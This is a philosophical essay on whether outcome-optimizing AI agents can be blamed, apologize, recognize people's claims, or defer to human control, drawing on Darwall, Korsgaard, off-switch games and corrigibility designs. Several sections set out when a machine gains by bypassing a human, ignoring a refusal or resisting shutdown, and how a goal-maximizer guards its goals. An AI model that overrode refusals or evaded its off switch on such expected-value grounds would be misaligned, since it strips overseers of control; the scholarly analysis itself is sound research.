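It would also be too strict to require apologies to be sincere. The philosopher J. L. Austin held that an insincere promise abuses the procedure for promising but is still a promise, and one can say the same about an insincere apology. If the optimizer tells Ana that it wronged her, she can quote its words back to it and ask for compensation. Similarly, the anthropologist who accidentally speaks a dead chief's name may apologize to his family in the proper form, and they may be satisfied, even though she does not think the taboo binds her.

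An apology also repudiates what the offender did. The optimizer that correctly drove Ben would do the same tomorrow if the figures were the same, so it cannot honestly tell Ana that it now rejects the way it treated her. The optimizer that drove Ben by mistake can honestly withdraw its estimate of 12 and say that it will be more careful with its estimates. But it would keep its policy of breaking promises to Ana whenever someone else's trip is worth more.

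An offender who apologizes also leaves the victim free to refuse to forgive him. The optimizer may want Ana's forgiveness because she will be happier without the grudge and more willing to cooperate. But suppose it could end her resentment more reliably by slipping a harmless drug into her coffee. A person who meant his apology would see that the drug took away her decision whether to forgive him, while the optimizer would treat the apology and the drug as two ways to end her resentment and compare their side effects.

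### Sanctions and demands

Ana may not care whether the optimizer is sorry, as long as it keeps its promises in future. She could try to ensure this by penalizing it for breaking them. If the optimizer would gain 2 units by breaking a promise to her, but she can impose a penalty of 3 units, it will keep the promise.

Penalties designed for people might not work on an impartial optimizer. A selfish driver dislikes paying a fine because it leaves him with less money. The optimizer cares only about how much good the money does, so a fine may hardly bother it if the city spends the money well. It would mind a prison sentence more, because of the good it could have done outside.

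Darwall's main point about sanctions is that a threat is not the same as a demand. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups and, seeing him hesitate, reminds him that she may put him in detention. A bully could threaten him with the same detention, but the sergeant is also holding him to an order she thinks he must obey. If he accepts her authority, he has a reason to obey even when he could escape detention. In *Kant and the Second Person*, Schaab explains that Darwall calls the bully's approach "goading". Someone who goads a person relies on what that person already wants or fears, and does not ask him to accept that the demand is legitimate.

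*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when some day-care centers in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had started to treat lateness as a service they could buy. Other explanations are possible, such as that the small fine showed parents how little the centers could do to them. But if Gneezy and Rustichini are right, some parents had previously come on time because the staff could expect it of them, and the fine led them to think of lateness as something with a price, as an optimizer would have done all along.

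Strawson observed that offenders who feel guilty are often ready to accept punishment as their due, without resenting it as they would some other injury. An optimizer might not resent punishment either, because it does not resent anything, but it would submit only if submitting had better results than escaping.

### Is it fair to blame an optimizer?

Darwall says that blame comes with "an implicit RSVP". When the sergeant blames the private, she is telling him that he is to blame and that he should be able to see this for himself. She assumes that he can hold himself responsible by accepting her authority, a capacity Darwall calls "second-personal competence". An optimizer lacks this capacity, however well it can predict what people will demand.

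Gary Watson had earlier developed a similar idea in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). He interpreted the reactive attitudes as forms of moral address, which make sense only if the person addressed can understand the moral demand. This would explain why people do not resent infants, but it also seems to excuse the worst offenders. Watson discussed Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate their unfinished hamburgers. If Harris was so far outside the moral community that he could not understand its demands, he would be exempt from blame. Michael McKenna's *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) reports Watson's argument that Strawson's theory, so understood, would make extreme evil an excuse for itself. Robert H. Wallace calls this consequence disturbing.

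One could reply that a person who rejects a demand is different from one who cannot understand it. Harris may have known what his victims were entitled to and not cared. But this distinction leaves open what to say about an agent that understands the demand as well as anyone and cannot treat it as a reason.

Psychopaths are the nearest human comparison. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* distinguishes two senses of responsibility. Psychopaths are responsible for their actions in the sense that their actions express stable character traits. But it is less clear that they are *accountable*, meaning that they are proper targets for resentment and punishment. On one leading view, accountability requires an ability to recognize reasons and regulate one's behavior by them.

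Researchers disagree about how much psychopaths fail to recognize. James Blair (1995) compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. Most people think that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong. Blair's psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of act as wrong even if someone in authority allowed them, but they might have been trying to impress the interviewer. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of the task in which calling everything wrong would not improve their scores, and found that those with more psychopathic traits did about as well overall as the others.

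An optimizer could do very well on such tests. It need not be impulsive or callous, as psychopaths often are, and it might grieve for Ana while it drove the other way. Its case is clearer than theirs in one respect. We know that paying more attention would not make it appreciate her claim, because it has no reasons of that kind.

Whether this makes it unfair to blame the optimizer depends partly on what makes blame unfair. Smith, in *Gary Watson*, argues that people are at fault when they had a decisive reason not to do harm and had the capacity to control themselves, but failed to exercise it. Someone has this capacity, roughly, if he exercises it in possible situations very like the actual one. The optimizer would have driven Ana if her trip had been worth 13 units instead of 10, but there is no nearby situation in which it drives her because she is entitled to the lift. It might, however,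 have had the capacity to estimate the value of Ben's trip correctly and failed to exercise it. So by Smith's test, it could be at fault for a bad estimate but not for ignoring Ana's claim, which is what she resents.

Shoemaker (2018), in *Cruel Jokes and Normative Competence*, likewise opposes philosophers who hold agents responsible even when those agents have no competence with moral norms. On the other side, Hieronymi argues in *The Force and Fairness of Blame* (2004) that blame gets its force from the judgment that someone showed ill will or disregard, and that if this judgment is true, the offender's inability to do better does not make it unfair. Ana can truthfully judge that her claim counted in the optimizer's decision only through the effects of disappointing her.

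Hieronymi seems right that this judgment is not unfair. But blaming someone often involves more than judging him. People also demand an explanation and wait for him to admit that he was wrong. Ana would be wasting her time if she waited for the optimizer to do this, though she would not be treating it unfairly. Punishing it would need a different justification, such as protecting other people from broken promises.

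Scolding the optimizer might still do some good. Strawson pointed out that parents hold young children responsible before they fully are, and that these rehearsals gradually become the actual practice of holding someone responsible. A girl whose parents keep making her apologize to her brother may eventually see that he had something to complain about. If the optimizer didn't change in this way, the same treatment would only improve its estimates of how much trouble her brother would cause.

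## Artificial agents that defer to people

People who cannot hold an optimizer accountable for what it did may at least want to be able to stop it. An ordinary outcome-optimizer has a reason to prevent this, because once it is off it can no longer bring about the outcomes it values. A machine that cared only about fetching coffee would have this reason even if it placed no value on its own survival. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's values so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

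*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that wants whatever is good for a particular person but does not know exactly what that is. Such a machine may leave its off switch alone, because it would learn something it needs to know about her good if she decided to press it.

### A machine that asks first

In the game, a machine considering an act has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The machine tries to maximize her utility, but she cannot specify her preferences precisely enough for it to know how much the act is worth to her.

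The machine can infer from the human's decision whether the act is good or bad for her. If she stops the machine, it no longer has an incentive to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the act would be good or bad for her.

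Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. If *p* is 0.6, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits and she never makes a mistake, the outcome is worth 10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Then:

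- Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).
- Waiting is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

Waiting therefore beats acting only while *e* is below 1 − *p*:

| Probability that the act is good | Acting at once | Waiting, no errors | Waiting, 10% errors | Waiting beats acting if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
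| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

The machine does the right thing with probability *p* if it acts, and the human gets the right result with probability 1 − *e* if it waits. So it waits only while the human is more likely to be right. This condition is very close to Raz's normal justification thesis, and the human has authority over the machine only in the sense that an expert in Chinese cooking has authority over someone making dinner.

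Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes not defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer him an off switch, because it has little left to learn about what it should do and he is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. This is reasonable for a toddler, but the game distinguishes adults from toddlers only by how often they err and how much the machine can still learn from them. So if a medical machine were 95% sure that Bob would be better off with a feeding tube, and patients in his position misjudged their own good 10% of the time, it would do better not to ask him.

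### A "no" as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose choice is unrelated to how good the act is. The machine then never does better by waiting for her choice, and her pressing the switch has no more bearing on its decision than lightning cutting its power would. Her refusal counts only as evidence about her utility, so it works as testimony and not as a demand.

A person's refusal can be too weak as evidence to change the machine's mind. If the machine is 95% sure that an act is good and the person errs 10% of the time, her refusal lowers its confidence only to about 68%, so it would still expect to do good by going ahead. In the game, it stops only because she has switched it off. The machine decides only whether to give her the chance to do that, so it never has to comply with a refusal it could ignore.

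Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example to distinguish listening from deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If her answer perfectly reveals what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks. But Alice may misspeak, lie or deceive herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

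The tolerated error rate here is much lower than the 10% the earlier formula gives for the same level of confidence, because the stakes are unequal. Alice gains 45 on average from getting the hotel if she wants it, and loses only 5 if she doesn't.

Suppose the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, and Rob can hear Alice's answer and is free to act on it or ignore it. Rob is willing to hear the answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. If she says no, Rob should be about 84% sure that she does not want the hotel, but it should still book it, because she would gain much more from the booking if her answer was a mistake than she would lose if it was not.

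Neth grants that Rob is acting sensibly given its beliefs, but points out that this defense depends on Rob's initial beliefs being reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. If a plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange, people would want a machine to ask first, even if it was nearly certain of the answer.

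Neth's other argument is that the machine may choose not to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, but his proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. A real machine also has reason to doubt that it will revise its beliefs correctly, since exact revision is computationally intractable in general. These are good objections to the claim that the machine is guaranteed to choose to learn. But even a machine that met all of Good's conditions would treat Alice only as a source of information.

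### When the machine knows more

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the act. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and show that a machine may then bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a woman wants her AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

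| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This policy is worth 1 overall. They do better if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since that loses at most 1. This second policy is worth 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other policy does better.

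The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has written. Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the pair lose nothing by leaving the decision to her. This resembles what Bob's doctor did when she explained the risks and benefits of the tube and left the choice to him. But the pair also lose nothing by leaving the decision to the assistant if the woman can tell it everything she has observed. Bob's right to refuse surgery, by contrast, does not pass to his doctor once he has described his symptoms and preferences in enough detail.

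Partial remedies can make a machine defer to a human less often. Garber and colleagues found cases in which this happens when the human is given more information or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. Sharing information never lowers the value that the best joint policy achieves, but that policy may have the machine ask the human less often.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that machines that would each defer when alone may not defer as a group. They first consider a single machine whose beliefs about the act's value form a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The machine waits as long as *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*, where *β* measures how erratic the human is.

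Suppose *σ* is 2 and *β* is 0.5, which puts the upper limit at 4. Two machines are each considering an act with an expected value of 2, so either would wait if the other were off. But if the two acts together produce a bonus of 3, each machine expects to add 5 by acting when the other acts. That is above the limit, so neither has a reason to ask the human, even though she judges as well as before and the decision is still as much hers.

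### Ranking deference above everything else

In all these games, the machine stops deferring when deferring loses too much value. A designer could prevent this by penalizing it for acting without asking. In the example with values of +10 and −10, a penalty of 2 raises the human error rate at which the machine stops deferring by 20 percentage points. A machine that is 95% sure it is right would then defer to a human who errs up to 25% of the time, instead of 5%. With a penalty of more than 10, it would defer however sure it was and however often the human erred.

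*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops this idea into a full design. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent adds up five separate scores, each multiplied by a weight. The score for deference has the largest weight, followed by those for keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. For deference, the agent gets +1 if it waits for the human and −1 if it acts without her or switches itself off.

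The weights are far enough apart that deference always takes priority. This requires the weight on deference to exceed the sum of the weight on truthfulness, half the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the most the task could contribute. It works only if the value of the task has an upper limit, since otherwise a valuable enough task would outweigh deference.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the game, such an agent always waits when it can. It scores waiting for its own sake, so it waits regardless of the human's errors or what each of them knows. For agents that act over many steps and have learned their scores imperfectly, Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation has an upper limit.

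This design fits Bob's complaint much better than the original game does. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can do more harm than good on average, and a beneficial one can resist shutdown. Nayebi's own agent does at least as much good as harm on average if the human stops it whenever she expects stopping to be better and shutdown is not itself harmful on average. A claim is independent of benefit in a similar way, since Bob is entitled to refuse the tube even if refusing is bad for him. An agent with Nayebi's scores would wait for his answer even if it was certain that he would get it wrong.

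This agent still adds the value of the task to its total, so the human's will is not, strictly speaking, structurally decisive for it in Groll's sense. It may seem to be, because the task's value is always too small to matter. This difference never shows in what the agent does in the game, though other differences would.

Suppose Alice gets tired of being asked about hotels and tells Rob to book whatever it likes from now on. If Rob recognized her authority, it would stop asking, because the decision was hers and she has handed it over. But an assistant with Nayebi's scores gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, whatever Alice has told it, so it would keep asking. She can refuse any booking but cannot release Rob from having to ask, whereas Nip could release Tuck from his debt.

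It also matters who controls the agent. Suppose a hospital's surgical machine answers to an administrator and proposes to give Bob the tube. It tells her the truth, waits for her decision and operates when she approves. It has deferred perfectly to her, but not to Bob, who said no. The five scores don't require it to give his refusal any weight, so an obedient machine can help its overseer wrong other people.

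A designer could add entries for permission given in advance and for patients' refusals, but that would mean copying people's claims into the scores one at a time, as with Mary's driveway. Nayebi's agent values obedience, specifically having asked its overseer. It conforms to her demands much more reliably than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' machine does, but not because she has standing to make them.

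That may be an advantage for safety. An agent that recognized authority would also have views about the limits of that authority, and might refuse to stop because it thought the person at the switch had no right to stop it. A good nurse would defy the administrator and leave Bob alone. A machine as independent as the nurse but with poor judgment about who is entitled to what would be dangerous, so designers who do not yet trust their machines' judgment have a reason to prefer obedience.

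### Are language models outcome-optimizers?

The machines in these games maximize expected utility by assumption, but it is much less clear that existing systems do. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it toward responses that score well with human raters or automated graders. This optimization process does not necessarily produce a model that is itself an optimizer.

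Some kinds of training may still encourage optimizing. If developers reward a model only for completing difficult tasks, it may learn to look for any way to complete them, including ways that nobody would have allowed. The same model might then act like an optimizer when writing software and like a considerate listener when someone asks for advice.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that developers should not aim just to satisfy people's preferences. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This leaves room for claims, since a nurse's role, for example, includes not treating patients who refuse. An agent can follow a role's standards without recognizing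 a claim, as Darwall's careful walker shows. But the walker's rule is entirely his own, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the people affected a say in the standards.

OpenAI has decided against building a benevolent optimizer. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec and any relevant instructions from OpenAI, developers or users, even when not everyone would like the outcome.

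OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Such judgment could easily lead back to paternalism, and the new version warns against that in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a user asks for help with an angry email that he might regret sending, the model may point this out and help him think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide "as a decision the user has already made".

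Sabina missed that distinction when she paid off Ernest's debts without asking him. In the off-switch game, a machine that could predict the human's answer perfectly would have no reason to wait for it, but under the new Spec, the model should leave the decision to the user however good its prediction is. Mowshowitz also reports that under the Spec, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, flag their disagreements, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action.

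Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, relies more on good values and judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules. But the constitution gives special status to instructions to stop. Claude may refuse, as a conscientious objector, to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent. If an appropriate person tells it to stop or pause, however, it may say that it disagrees, but it should not resist by lying, sabotage or trying to escape.

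So the people who oversee Claude can always stop it but cannot always make it act. Similarly, Bob can refuse surgery but cannot necessarily demand it. The restriction to appropriate people also means that Claude has to consider who is giving the instruction, not just whether someone has pressed a switch.

These documents describe what the companies want, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may fall short of its constitution. Anthropic's research page, *Alignment*, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Such actions do not by themselves show that a model is an optimizer. An optimizer would work around any restriction that prevented a better outcome, but an employee in a hurry might also work around one while knowing that he was not allowed to.

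Researchers would learn more by varying how forgiving the person is, as in the case of Bob's doctor. They could tell a model that a user who has refused help would never find out if he were helped anyway, or would be delighted by the next day, and see whether this made the model more likely to override him. If it did not, that would be some evidence of recognition, though a model that had only learned a firm rule about refusals would behave the same way.

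### Can an AI system be accountable?

Even a model that reliably stopped when told to might be unable to answer for what it had already done. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that current language models cannot do so, and that making them more capable would not help. On this account, accountability is a standing within a practice in which others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlements, rather than an ability that a system has. When people talk with language models, only the people have this standing. They decide whether the model's output counts as correct or justified, and they are responsible for what they do with it.

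Fenoglio concludes that no test of a model's behavior could establish that the model was accountable. Some models can predict their own behavior or describe tendencies acquired in training, but an accurate self-report is not a commitment that others can hold the model to. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the necessary standing.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) starts instead from the abilities a software agent would need to be accountable. It draws on research about human organizations that divides accountability into three phases: the agent gives an account of its conduct, the other party questions it and hears its defense, and the other party then reaches a judgment. Beforehand, the agent has to foresee that it may need to explain itself and decide which records to keep. If the judgment goes against it, the agent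 may have to correct the error, pay compensation or change its procedures to prevent a repeat, but it need not be punished.

An outcome-optimizer could do all of this. After breaking its promise to drive Ana to her interview, it could show her its estimates, answer her questions, pay for her taxi to another interview and improve its forecasts. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder at goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. Darwall would call this goading. The abilities Cranefield and Oren describe do not include second-personal competence, and the main purposes of those abilities, control and learning, do not require it.

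Standing does not require it either. The law lets people sue companies, although a company cannot feel guilty. A legislature could also let people sue an AI system that had its own money, and Ana could then make the optimizer compensate her. The optimizer would be part of a practice of accountability, but it would still pay only because paying had better results than refusing.

Standing also cannot depend entirely on what a practice confers. Courts in the American South would not hear an enslaved man's testimony against a white man, but he had still been wronged and could say so. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people belonged to a wider practice because they exchanged reasons and demands with those around them. That seems true, but it means their place in the practice came at least partly from what they could do, and a machine's abilities could matter in the same way.

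On Darwall's view, everyone able to take part in making demands has equal authority to make them. If an AI system ever became able to hold itself responsible to Ana because it accepted her authority, it could therefore make demands of her too, and she would have to answer to it.

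## Whether rational agency requires recognizing claims, and what follows for orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis implies that designers cannot count on every sufficiently intelligent machine coming to respect people's authority by reasoning, so they may have to teach machines to respect it.

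The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, not which are easy to build.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates how little this includes with a character from Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks he is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still plan brilliantly around this preference. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them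 and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

Constitutivists think that being an agent rules out more goals than this. Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, defines constitutivism as the view that the nature of a thing explains the fundamental norms that apply to it. Some followers of Kant have tried to show that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to valuing every rational agent. If they are right, no rational agent could consistently aim to turn everyone into paperclips.

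### Korsgaard's route from oneself to everyone

Korsgaard begins with one person making up his mind. Suppose Tuck is inclined to keep Nip's money because he wants a new coat. Since he is self-conscious, he can notice this and ask whether wanting a coat is a reason to keep the money. If he decides it is, he adopts a principle, and if he decides it isn't, he forbids himself to act on the inclination. Either way he gives himself a law, and he answers to himself if he breaks it. Korsgaard describes this as a second person within. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that someone who grants his own choices this authority must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to choose for reasons.

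It is not obvious why he must value the same capacity in Nip. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs the argument that Korsgaard gave in her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009):

1. To act together with another person, I must respect her humanity. A teacher and a student who are looking for a time to meet, for example, must each treat the other's reasons as bearing on their own decision.
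2. I must act together with myself, since my plans come to nothing unless my later self carries them out.
3. I cannot limit this cooperation to a particular set of selves, such as my own present and future ones, because actions make selves what they are, so their boundaries are not settled in advance.
4. So I must respect everyone's humanity.

Walden accepts something like step 1, but only for close cooperation, and he notes that a person could make it his policy to break off such cooperation as soon as exploiting his partner would benefit him. He answers step 3 with the example of a homesteader who has just started building. The homesteader does not yet have a house with definite boundaries, but if a neighbor proposes that they build a duplex, he can still say that he would rather work on his own house. Walden also compares the inference to step 4 with an ancient puzzle about baldness. No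 exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, a person may have only a vague idea of whom he cooperates with and still definitely exclude someone.

These objections seem decisive, and an outcome-optimizer can resist the argument even earlier, at step 2. A paperclip maximizer also depends on its later self, but Bostrom explains that it has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, since a later self with other goals would make fewer paperclips. It can therefore secure its later self's cooperation without respecting that self, by making sure that it wants paperclips too.

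Another of Korsgaard's arguments starts from the idea that if being an agent is enough to give my humanity value, it must be enough to give yours value too. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, finds this argument more promising but concludes that her version also fails to establish a universal morality, though someone else's version might succeed.

Even a successful argument of this type might not show that others have claims on us. Korsgaard concedes that the second person within supports only the conclusion that "I owe it to *myself* to treat you in a certain way". Feinberg's small boy, who would apologize to his father but not to the brother he kicked, could accept that conclusion. Samuel, in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, discusses a related charge by Tarasenko-Struc (2020), that on Korsgaard's view other people can obligate us only because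 we grant them the authority to do so. Samuel compares this to a president who appoints an official to oversee him. The president can obey the official for years, but he can end the appointment as soon as he gets an order he dislikes. Hobbes made the same complaint about a person who binds only himself.

### Darwall's route from demands to equal dignity

Korsgaard agrees that Darwall's second-personal reasons supply what is missing here, and calls them an important advance. She and Darwall disagree about where to begin. According to a review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall had Kantian roots but now denies that anyone can find the moral law in the idea of rational agency alone.

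Darwall supports this with a character he calls the naive practical reasoner, whom Korsgaard describes in her commentary. This person treats his desires as perceptions of what is valuable and acts to bring about whatever seems valuable to him, so he is in effect an outcome-optimizer. Darwall thinks the reasoner is missing some reasons but finds him perfectly intelligible as an agent, since he deliberates and follows a norm he has made his own. So if he never learns to respect anyone, his deliberation need not be at fault.

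On Darwall's view, the agent learns this when somebody addresses him. The idea comes from Fichte's *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97), in which one free agent calls on another with an *Aufforderung*, or summons. Giladi (2023) loosely defines a summons as a call to limit one's own freedom by recognizing another free agent.

In *History of Modern Ethics*, Darwall explains why Fichte thought a person needs someone else to become aware of himself as free to act on reasons that do not come from his own desires. Suppose Darwall is thirsty after a long run, and the only drink in the house is a syrupy soda. He wants it, but he waits because he knows it will not quench his thirst and Rosemarie will soon be back with some Gatorade. He has corrected his desire, but only by thinking harder about what would satisfy him. If Rosemarie instead asks him to go to the store for her, she offers him a reason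 that comes from her will. He may refuse, but in considering her request he becomes aware of her as a source of reasons and of himself as having this freedom.

The step from there to equality is easiest to follow in Korsgaard's summary, which uses the example of a military order. A commander who wants a soldier to obey for the right reason, and not just from fear, must suppose that he can see for himself why her rank gives him a reason to obey. She therefore assumes a point of view that they share. From that point of view, she addresses him as a person who happens to be under her command, and he has the same standing as she does to judge whether the reason is good. So she may not order him to do what he could not reasonably accept as a free and rational being. Darwall argues that anyone who makes a sincere demand takes on the same commitment to the other person's equal dignity.

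This argument may prove less than Darwall hopes. The commander has to assume that the soldier can see why rank matters as well as she can, but people can be equally good judges of a rule that gives them very unequal positions. Darwall also has to show that the soldier could reasonably reject some rules because of how they treat *him*, which is hard to establish without assuming that his objections count as much as anyone else's.

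Korsgaard published her criticisms in *Ethics* in 2007, and Darwall's *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* appeared in the same issue. Darwall had conceded that people could coherently avoid making demands, though it would be hard, since even Stalin felt resentment and tried to justify himself. Korsgaard objects that if people learn they are free only by making and answering demands, then free agents who happened to find demands easy to avoid might never have discovered their freedom. She also asks how someone who makes a demand can presuppose that the hearer is free if the speaker has no other way of knowing about freedom. On Korsgaard's own view, nobody faces this problem, because everyone who deliberates already answers to herself.

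This is an advantage of Korsgaard's starting point, but the same starting point makes it hard for her to show that an agent must recognize other people's claims. Darwall's argument involves another person from the start, but it doesn't apply to an agent that never makes a demand.

### Does agency itself require other people?

Samuel suggests removing the gap by making agency itself social. For Korsgaard, he says, agents are social from the "inside out", since each has a relation to herself that she can extend to others if there are any. For Fichte and Hegel, by contrast, someone is an agent only if she already stands in relations of mutual recognition with actual people.

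Samuel uses "recognition" to mean a practical attitude that need not involve an explicit belief. Someone who recognizes an object as holy handles it carefully and is anxious when others don't. If she also recognizes another person as a judge of what is holy, and sees him handle an unfamiliar bowl in the same way, she will be inclined to treat it as holy too. She may decide that he is mistaken. But if she regards him merely as an unreliable detector of holy things, his disagreement gives her no reason to examine herself. Samuel argues that she learns to step back from her own inclinations only when she meets someone whom she recognizes as judging *her*, and who knows that she recognizes this.

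Mutual recognition requires more than two people recognizing each other separately. Samuel imagines seeing a friend across a park while she looks into a restaurant window. She sees his reflection in the glass but cannot tell that he is looking at her, and he does not know that she has noticed him. Each recognizes the other, but they have not yet interacted.

This is plausible as a description of childhood. *Fichte's Developmental View of Self-Consciousness* interprets the summons as upbringing, through which a child first becomes able to respond to reasons and later becomes a political individual who respects other people's rights. Walden proposes something similar for adults. He thinks a person's agency depends on other people being able to interpret her, and that this obliges her to recognize a distinctive authority in them. He thinks a general duty of respect follows, but he does not expect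 a long list of duties.

Neither proposal clearly applies to a machine. Engineers might give it the ability to examine its own reasoning without anyone having raised it as a child is raised. A chess program that learns by playing against itself discovers its mistakes by losing, without having to recognize its opponent as someone. Samuel could answer that the program revises only its estimates of moves, not its goal of winning. That is true, but an outcome-optimizer also revises only its estimates of the means, and it can still be very effective.

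Samuel himself doubts that one can deduce a morality from mutual recognition. He mentions Jesuits in early America who baptized the people they enslaved. The Jesuits recognized these people as human beings with souls to save, but kept them enslaved.

### An agent that never makes a claim

An outcome-optimizer can deal with people in many ways that do not presuppose any authority. It can offer Ana money for her car, threaten to report her to the police unless she sells it, or predict that she will sell if it waits until her rent is due. If she takes the money and keeps the car, it will stop dealing with her, just as a man stops putting coins into a broken vending machine, but it will have no complaint against her.

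People have cooperated on terms nearly as bare as these. Herodotus reports that Carthaginian merchants traded with a people on the Atlantic coast of Africa without speaking to them. The merchants laid out their goods on the beach, went back to their ships and lit a smoky fire. The local people came down, left some gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the merchants thought the gold was enough, they took it and sailed away. If not, they returned to their ships and waited for more. The traders may well have felt entitled to a fair price, but the arrangement would also have worked if each side had only predicted what the other would do.

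The merchants could inspect the gold before they left the goods, but cooperation is harder when one side has to go first, although the prospect of future dealings helps. Suppose a partnership with Ana earns the optimizer 10 units a month, and it could gain 60 units once by cheating her, after which she would leave. If the partnership has a chance *q* of lasting into each following month, honest dealing is worth 10/(1 − *q*) on average. This is 100 units if *q* is 90%, which is more than the optimizer would gain by cheating, but only 50 if *q* is 80%. The optimizer will therefore be honest as long as *q* is above about 83%.

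Bostrom points out that an agent nobody trusts misses out on good deals, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal. It could then keep its word to Ana even in the last month of their partnership. This would make it fully reliable, but valuing a world in which it keeps its promises is different from accepting that it owes Ana anything.

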